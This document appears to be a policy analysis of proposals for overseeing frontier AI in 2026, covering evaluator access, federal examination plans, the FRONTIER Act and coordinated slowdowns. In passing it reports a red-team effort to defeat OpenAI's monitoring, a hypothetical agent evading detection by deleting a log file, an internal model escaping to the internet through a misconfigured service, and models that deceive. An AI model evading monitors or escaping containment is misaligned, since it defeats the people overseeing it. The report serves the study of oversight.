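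Published evidence helps readers judge a company's claims about its safeguards. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses. Readers can therefore reject any claim that the monitoring caught everything at the time of the test.

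More detailed evidence would allow better conclusions. Suppose investigators staged 200 harmful actions and the monitoring caught 190, or 95%. If the agent had deleted the same log file in all ten missed cases, an agent that discovered this trick might escape detection nearly every time, despite the high overall success rate. Two auditors could reach opposite opinions from these results, and someone who read only their opinions would never learn about the log file. Readers who saw the results could debate whether the trick is realistic, and other companies could check their own systems for the same weakness.

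The evidence would still leave some doubt. The staged actions may not resemble what a real agent would try, and a newer model may find tricks that the investigators didn't think of.

### Whose questions to answer

Some evaluators think checking companies' claims can start now. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside a company, try to verify or falsify its safety claims, and publicly report what they find. Many of the paper's principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend.

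Despite their differences, Apollo Research and Cotra both want outsiders to see far more than a finished model, and both want the results published. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident arose during development, long before the usual pre-release tests, so those tests could not have caught it.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI also partly addresses Cotra's complaint about vague claims. Apollo will assess four specific ones: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Trying to disprove claims this precise looks much like the science Cotra wants.

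They still differ on where an investigation should start. Evaluators who start from a list of claims may overlook a danger that isn't on it, and Cotra believes the companies' current lists are incomplete. But an open-ended investigation may not produce a clear answer that a regulator or a company's board could act on. Cotra's open-ended approach seems better suited to a field whose researchers don't yet know what the main problems are, and precise claims will become more useful as they learn more.

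### When a company can refuse

The greatest weakness of this approach is that companies decide whether to admit investigators and can limit what they study. On September 12, 2026, after a similar pledge from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators and give them the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

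OpenAI described giving evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR's first alignment assessment covers only the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the assessment would not cover a serious problem in another run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

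Other developers may not take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined METR's pilot, but the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. METR has tested models from both without the companies' involvement. Such tests are limited to the behavior of released models, so they can't show how a company monitors its internal agents or what it has yet to release.

Proponents reply that waiting for a law would waste time when some companies are already willing to start. GovAI and Apollo Research both present their recommendations as a starting point. The first investigations can show what access evaluators need and which questions they can answer, giving legislators evidence on which to base a law. Openness about redactions also puts some pressure on companies, because readers can see when a company has withheld something important. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements as voluntary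 steps and hoped they would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised.

This is a good reason to begin with companies that volunteer, but it doesn't justify relying on them. A company can decline to renew an agreement after an embarrassing report, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to sign one. Cotra's own goal of uniform standards would require some way to compel companies to meet them. SB 53 doesn't provide one, because a company can meet its duty to report on the role of outside evaluators by saying they had no role.

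## The case for government examination and confidential filings

A government can compel a company to open its records, which invited investigators can't do, and it can keep what it learns away from rivals and attackers. Supporters of government examination want governments to do both. They also want officials to set the safety standard that each company now sets for itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, turned this view into a detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. Under it, the government would write the standards, and developers would advise because they know the technology best.

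Officials would need some information that should not be published. For example, a regulator could have read, in confidence, the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Governments also have secret information of their own. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), another proposal for a federal law, gives officials a central role partly because no private company can match their classified intelligence and weapons expertise. An examiner with both could compare a model's advice on a nerve agent with what the government knows about real nerve agents.

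### From company promises to a federal standard

ARI's plan would regulate a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would therefore cover a well-funded company with nothing yet to sell, which could escape California's heavier duties because those depend on revenue. The regulator would review the computing threshold regularly, because computation is an imperfect guide to capability. The rules would apply to models a company uses internally as well as those it releases.

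Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five risks: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; hacking; automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would have to describe its tests, explain why they are sufficient, state which results would make it act, and say when it would notify the federal government.

So far this resembles California's law, but here the regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them periodically, using the companies' own commitments, government testing, independent research and the results of past examinations. The details could change as the science improved, but the margin of safety could never fall. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could require every company to adopt it. That gives a company some reason to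 keep a costly new safeguard secret, although its competitors would have to pay for it too.

Examiners would then ask whether a company follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). If a company promised to test every model for hacking ability before using it internally, and did so with twenty easy puzzles, it would pass on compliance but fail on adequacy. ARI would eventually let private verifiers judge compliance but never adequacy, because adequacy judgments also shape the next set of standards.

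The government would test the models and also assign a team to monitor each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest American banks. Testing may show that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while the team may find that the company never ran a test it had promised.

Private verifiers would take on more of the examining over three phases. In the first, the government would do all of it, because ARI sees no healthy market of verifiers yet. In the second, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer. In the third, two verifiers would do most of the examining, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Each risk could move through the phases at its own pace, so private verifiers might examine hacking risks while only the government examined the risk of losing control. Fees would pass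 through a fund run by the regulator, to make verifiers less dependent on the companies they examine.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expects the government to need help from private verifiers because of the volume of work, but it designed its plan to function even if a good market for verification never appears. Officials would continue to do some examinations for every risk so that they could check the verifiers' work. ARI has also argued that no arrangement of private verifiers can replace the government's authority to act when those verifiers fail.

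### One quarterly filing

ARI singles out the automation of AI research for extra reporting. As AI systems do more of the building of better ones, capabilities may grow faster than a regulator can revise its standards, and people may supervise less of the work when supervision matters most. ARI modeled the extra reporting on financial regulation, under which companies listed on American stock exchanges report every quarter and announce major events in between.

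Suppose a developer files its report for the second quarter of 2028. For each category of research activity, it must state what share of its computing power went to AI systems working autonomously. ARI envisages four categories but names only one, "safety, evaluation, and oversight". In that category, the share has risen from 10% to 30% since the previous quarter. The company may also estimate how many hours of human work the systems replaced, but ARI treats such estimates as a supplement because they are harder to audit.

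The company must also report how much of this work people checked. In the first quarter, its AI systems produced 10,000 pieces of work, and staff checked 800 of them, or 8%. In the second, the systems produced 50,000 and staff checked 1,000, or 2%. Staff checked more pieces, but the number left unchecked rose from 9,200 to 49,000.

The regulator sees all of this and knows which company it comes from. ARI proposes that officials judge human oversight by whether people can and do intervene before the AI's work feeds into further research, whether the volume and speed of that work leave time for a real assessment, whether supervisors have the information to verify that a system is safe, and whether people keep control of the important decisions. The figures here give reason to doubt that the staff can keep up. The regulator could send examiners, or hire a verifier, to inspect the company's internal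 records. The findings might lead to stricter reporting duties, count against the company in its compliance examination or influence the next federal standards. Officials could not penalise the company merely for telling the truth, but they could do so for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records.

If the share had jumped to 30% mid-quarter, the company would have had four business days after discovering the change to file a separate report. ARI requires these reports for a "material" change but doesn't define the word. If the share had instead risen by a point or two each week, each increase might have looked immaterial, and the regulator would have learned of the total only from the quarterly filing.

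The public would get a summary of the safety category and, once a year, a government report combining information from all the companies. The summary might show the fall in checking, depending on how much detail the rules required. If the same fall occurred in one of the other three categories, the public would have only the combined report. If four other companies each checked 20% of their AI systems' work, a simple average would be 16.4%, and nobody outside the government could tell that one company was checking 2%. ARI accepts this because it considers the safety category less commercially sensitive than the others and more useful to the public.

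### Whether the examiner can stop a release

ARI would allow senior officials to issue emergency orders when a danger develops faster than the standards can change. An order could halt training, internal use or release, require particular safeguards, or recall a model already in service. It would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

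ARI expects officials to rarely need this power, because every safety framework would already have to state when the company will stop. If people disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would pause until they agreed. This rule is demanding because one unresolved disagreement could delay a model for months.

OpenAI would let developers decide whether to release their models. Its plan would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the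 model without penalty.

OpenAI wants CAISI to build expertise and credibility first, and leaves open the possibility of giving it more duties later. It also says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. That principle is hard to reconcile with a plan in which a developer may read an alarming government evaluation, publish it and release the model anyway. The plan also depends heavily on funding, because an agency with too few staff to finish its tests could not even delay a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that most of what the system would need, including defined thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments, does not exist yet, and that policymakers would largely have to build it.

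Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which argues that there should eventually be some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Anthropic sets out options without choosing one. An agency might fine a developer, bar it from deploying more models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could act if the developer had not completed the required reports or independent evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

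Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to seek these remedies in court, or might forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second restriction, the agency could not stop the release of a model that the government's scientists considered dangerous if the company and its evaluator both judged it safe. ARI's plan would let the agency block the release for 72 hours and then try to persuade a judge.

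The choice depends partly on whose mistakes seem worse. A company has money at stake in the release, and an evaluator may depend on the company for access. An official may be badly informed or may want to punish a company for political reasons. ARI's approach lets the government's experts act on their own judgment, which may be right when everyone else is wrong, and relies on the court to catch officials who act in bad faith. Anthropic's narrower option reduces that danger before a case reaches court, but an agency that can't use its own judgment gains little from hiring scientists.

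### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), combines parts of these plans. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Its text makes up one part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure officials could adjust. Large developers would publish and follow safety frameworks and report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive those reports. The very largest would also have to hire licensed independent verifiers for continuing assessments. An under secretary of commerce would set the minimum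 requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, adds that coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development, a condition the sponsors hope will spare startups.

The bill would also let the government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer could ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order and a report twice a year on how officials were using the power. A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. No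 federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Under ARI's plan, the government must go to court to keep an order in force, whereas under the bill the developer has to start the challenge. The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI, while ARI would let states go beyond the federal minimum.

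| | ARI | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million a year on training | The most capable models, with thresholds still to set | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties for larger developers |
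| Who examines | The government, later with private verifiers | CAISI before release, plus outside auditors and assessors | Independent evaluators, perhaps later the government | Licensed private verifiers for the largest developers |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, with court approval needed to continue past 72 hours | No | Several options, including court orders | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
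| State laws | States may be stricter | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces state rules only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals | No new state duties on the same risks |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on July 23. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

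An earlier Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, was more direct. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

### What Washington does without a law

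The federal government has begun to examine models, and at times to hold them back, without any of this legislation. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with developers to test models before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Axios also reported that CAISI's previous director had lost the job after four days, which suggests that a new examiner may have trouble keeping its staff.

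President Trump followed with an executive order on June 2 inviting companies to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, for a 30-day review. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the arrangement was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it told officials who they were. The administration agreed to a broad launch in early July. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes from these events, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing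 System*, that the president now controls the release of frontier models without authorisation from Congress.

ARI goes further, saying that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but it doesn't list the releases. The two cases from June show that the government can delay a model and that outsiders don't know what standard it applies. However, only Anthropic faced a legal restriction. OpenAI agreed to a request, probably with Anthropic's experience in mind. Two cases in one month, both before the administration had finished its testing framework, are weak evidence that it regularly prevents releases.

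The framework could have supplied the missing criteria. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework concerns models' hacking abilities. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed the measures it would use or when testing would start.

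The next day officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). Nolan reported that week that smaller developers objected to the secrecy (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). The White House had still not published the document on September 10, according to CBS News.

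On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others made a broader promise by signing a one-page White House accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

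In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its name follows Trump's order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

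Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the group's vice chairs, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The group's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Officials may therefore start to receive warnings before there is any federal standard to judge them against.

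### The trouble with secret oversight

The public can't easily tell whether a confidential regulator is doing its job. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the other, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor that the president's family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders wouldn't know if it had. He allows that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, which outsiders can't judge either.

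Secrecy can also favour large companies. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the testing framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. A startup can't prepare for a test it isn't allowed to read about, while its largest competitors may already know what the examiners are looking for.

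ARI helped lead that letter even though it favours confidential filings. Its blueprint would keep only sensitive information, such as trade secrets, confidential with the regulator. Anyone could read the companies' frameworks and the law that limits the officials' powers. This would deal with most of the complaint about unequal access.

Other replies rely on people outside the agency. Courts would review emergency orders, and under the FRONTIER Act Congress would see them. ARI also wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review each part of the system before the law expires after nine years. If the government had used ARI's emergency power to restrict Anthropic's models on June 12, it would have had to petition a court by June 15 or let the order lapse. But the FRONTIER Act bars officials from using other powers only when they act on the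 grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they might still restrict a model under export law for some other stated reason. Conner therefore wants disclosure and judicial review whatever power the government uses.

These checks work better against a regulator that does too much than against one that does too little. Suppose officials read the 2028 filing, notice that staff are checking only 2% of the AI systems' work, and do nothing because the company is politically important. There would be no order for a judge to review or for Congress to receive. A whistleblower might come forward, and the Government Accountability Office might find the file years later, but the problem could be hidden in an average in the annual report.

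Publishing what examiners find at each company would make such neglect easier to notice. ARI would have developers publish their own test results but would not require the regulator to publish its findings about a particular company. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for more openness here. OpenAI would make developers disclose the results of CAISI's evaluations. Anthropic would have independent evaluators publish reviews, in which they would say whether they disagree with the developer's conclusions and whether its redactions were justified. Congress could add either requirement to ARI's plan without making the quarterly filings public.

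## The case for limiting the capabilities themselves

Publication, outside investigation and government examination all tell people more about AI models, but none necessarily stops companies from building dangerous ones. A company could publish an accurate account of a dangerous model, let investigators confirm it, file the details with a regulator and then train a stronger one. Supporters of limits on capabilities think companies should build some capabilities later than they could, and perhaps never build others. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking.

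### From warning to limit

The argument starts from the claim that AI capabilities are growing faster than the means to control them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If this process no longer needed people, models could change faster than anyone could study them.

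OpenAI's experience gives the claim some support. In August 2026 the company paused some training to strengthen the isolated environments in which its models work. *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that on September 20 an internal model still reached the internet through a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses. One escape doesn't establish a trend, but this one happened even though the company was working hard to prevent it.

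The next premise is that a mistake may be irreversible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behave as badly but are more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Once an AI system has copied itself onto millions of other people's machines, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty car.

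Finally, no company can stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3 points and racing together at 1. If only one races, that outcome is worth 4 points to it and 0 to the other. Each company gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3.

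A shared rule can change this by fining companies that race. Suppose the fine is worth 2 points and officials detect a violation with probability *p*. Racing against a company that slows is then worth 4 − 2*p*, which is less than the 3 points from slowing only if *p* is above one half. The same threshold applies against a company that races. So a limit works only if outsiders are likely to notice a breach, and its supporters need reliable information from inside the companies as much as supporters of disclosure do.

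### A coordinated slowdown

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. The letter initially had 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The list later grew to more than 1,290 people, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

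The signers wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praised them for separating the groundwork for a future intervention from a call to intervene now. The tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

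Six weeks later Amodei argued that the slowdown should begin. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes even an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Companies in democratic countries would also agree to limit the rate of progress. Their governments would help, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

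*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had already paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered about two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. On August 7, OpenAI also confined its Astra model to a more secure research environment after early evidence that the model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

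Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI figures reported in 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the cut. The other models must therefore have been using almost three times as much computing power as the Astra class before the change, so the total fell by only about 2%.

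After the escape of September 20, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most advanced models. Eight days later it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic followed in November. It delayed pre-training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) and paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments and says that no incident caused the training delay.

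On the day Anthropic announced this, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Companies would need a shared measure of capability to know when they had reached the limit. Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better predictors. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

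So far each company has set its own limit and decides when to lift it. Amodei said Anthropic could extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An investigator could check the delay against records of how Anthropic used its chips. The 14-day wait would be harder to check because staff may still use the new model for safety and security research. The investigator would have to know the purpose of each job, and some research serves both permitted and restricted purposes.

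In 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, suggested that when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later pauses did not require other developers to pause.

Some critics think the companies are offering far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models will come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. A waiting period of 14 days per generation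 would then add at most 84 days.

### A licence to train or release

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Licensing would give the decision to a government. A company would have to wait for officials to agree before proceeding, whereas under the emergency powers in ARI's plan it could proceed until officials stopped it.

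Developers have asked for limits on capabilities before. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. OpenAI's 2026 plan is weaker because it lets the developer decide whether to release a model.

Amodei has moved toward licensing. In June 2026, he wanted governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) extended the idea to training. Under this proposal, government agencies or private testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could stop a training run inside a company as well as a release.

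Parekh describes the result as close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a model whose safeguards lagged behind its capabilities even if no disaster was imminent. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, allows restrictions only for an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined administrative process so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic had reason to ask for that because it withdrew two models in June under export controls.

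In September Amodei considered either capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the thresholds, because they reward a company for making its model safer. An advantage of the cap is that officials can calculate the size of a training run before it starts. They can't test a model's capabilities before it is trained, so to enforce thresholds they would have to predict those capabilities from smaller models or pause the run at intervals to test the model.

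The proposed law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Over Häggström's six generations, this would add 360 to 540 days, much closer to the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

To enforce these rules, the agency would need a risk assessment each time a company began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as test results and reports of serious incidents. Evaluators working inside the company would check that it followed the safety practices it described. Amodei would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but considers the safety standards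 Anthropic holds up for the industry "woefully inadequate".

### Prohibition until conditions are met

Other people want development to stop before it reaches superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

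Unlike the companies' proposals, the statement requires public buy-in. Amodei also thinks society should have a say, but under his plan an agency could approve a model that most people did not want. The signers would keep the prohibition even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, as long as the public remained unconvinced. This gives them a strong interest in disclosure, since people can't meaningfully consent to something they know little about.

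The statement is only a sentence or so long and doesn't define a computing limit, name anyone to judge whether scientists agree, or specify whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would show public buy-in. Its brevity probably helped people with very different politics to sign it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, proposed a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and several models had exceeded the proposed limit years earlier. People could still use existing AI systems that were safe.

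Because the governments involved would not trust each other, the draft relies heavily on verification. Members would track advanced AI chips and move any group more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so someone who hid a group that small could break the rules only very slowly.

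Better training methods could defeat a limit on computing alone. If researchers made training ten times more efficient, a permitted run could achieve what previously took 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part, because inspectors can't observe research as easily as they can count chips. Members would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. MIRI's researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

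| | What it limits | Who ends the limit | What others would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company slowdowns of 2026 | Some training, releases and research uses | The company | How the company used its chips and newest models |
| Amodei's proposed law | Training and release of models with inadequate safeguards; early use of new models to build better ones | A government agency | Risk assessments, test results and evaluators' findings |
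| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named; requires scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and some research | Member governments | Where AI chips are, what they are doing and what researchers are working on |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A global limit would need both the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed a July report recommending that the two countries agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

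The governments have put much less in writing. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a US-China dialogue on AI. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

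A hotline could help the two governments warn each other about an AI system spreading out of control. It wouldn't limit anyone's training or reveal how either government was using its chips.

### If the least careful developer keeps going

The main objection to any limit is that a developer who ignores it gains an advantage. If careful companies slow down, customers and investors may move to less careful ones, and if every American company slows down, a Chinese company may take the lead. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration even as the two companies agreed.

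OpenAI has said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Some people who replied to Amodei's November announcement hoped Google would crush both OpenAI and Anthropic, and one praised Google's latest model. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading the day of the announcement. A few comments and one morning of trading can't show how much a longer delay would hurt a company's competitive position.

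The usual reply is to limit every developer at once. A national law would cover American competitors but not Chinese ones. Amodei proposes limiting China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But according to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and the extra year or two he wants would use up all of it. Unless export controls widen the lead, he can't get that much time without China's cooperation.

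Supporters of a treaty conclude instead that the United States should seek China's agreement first. They point to nuclear arms control, in which rivals accepted limits because each could check on the other. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that delay would cost lives. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

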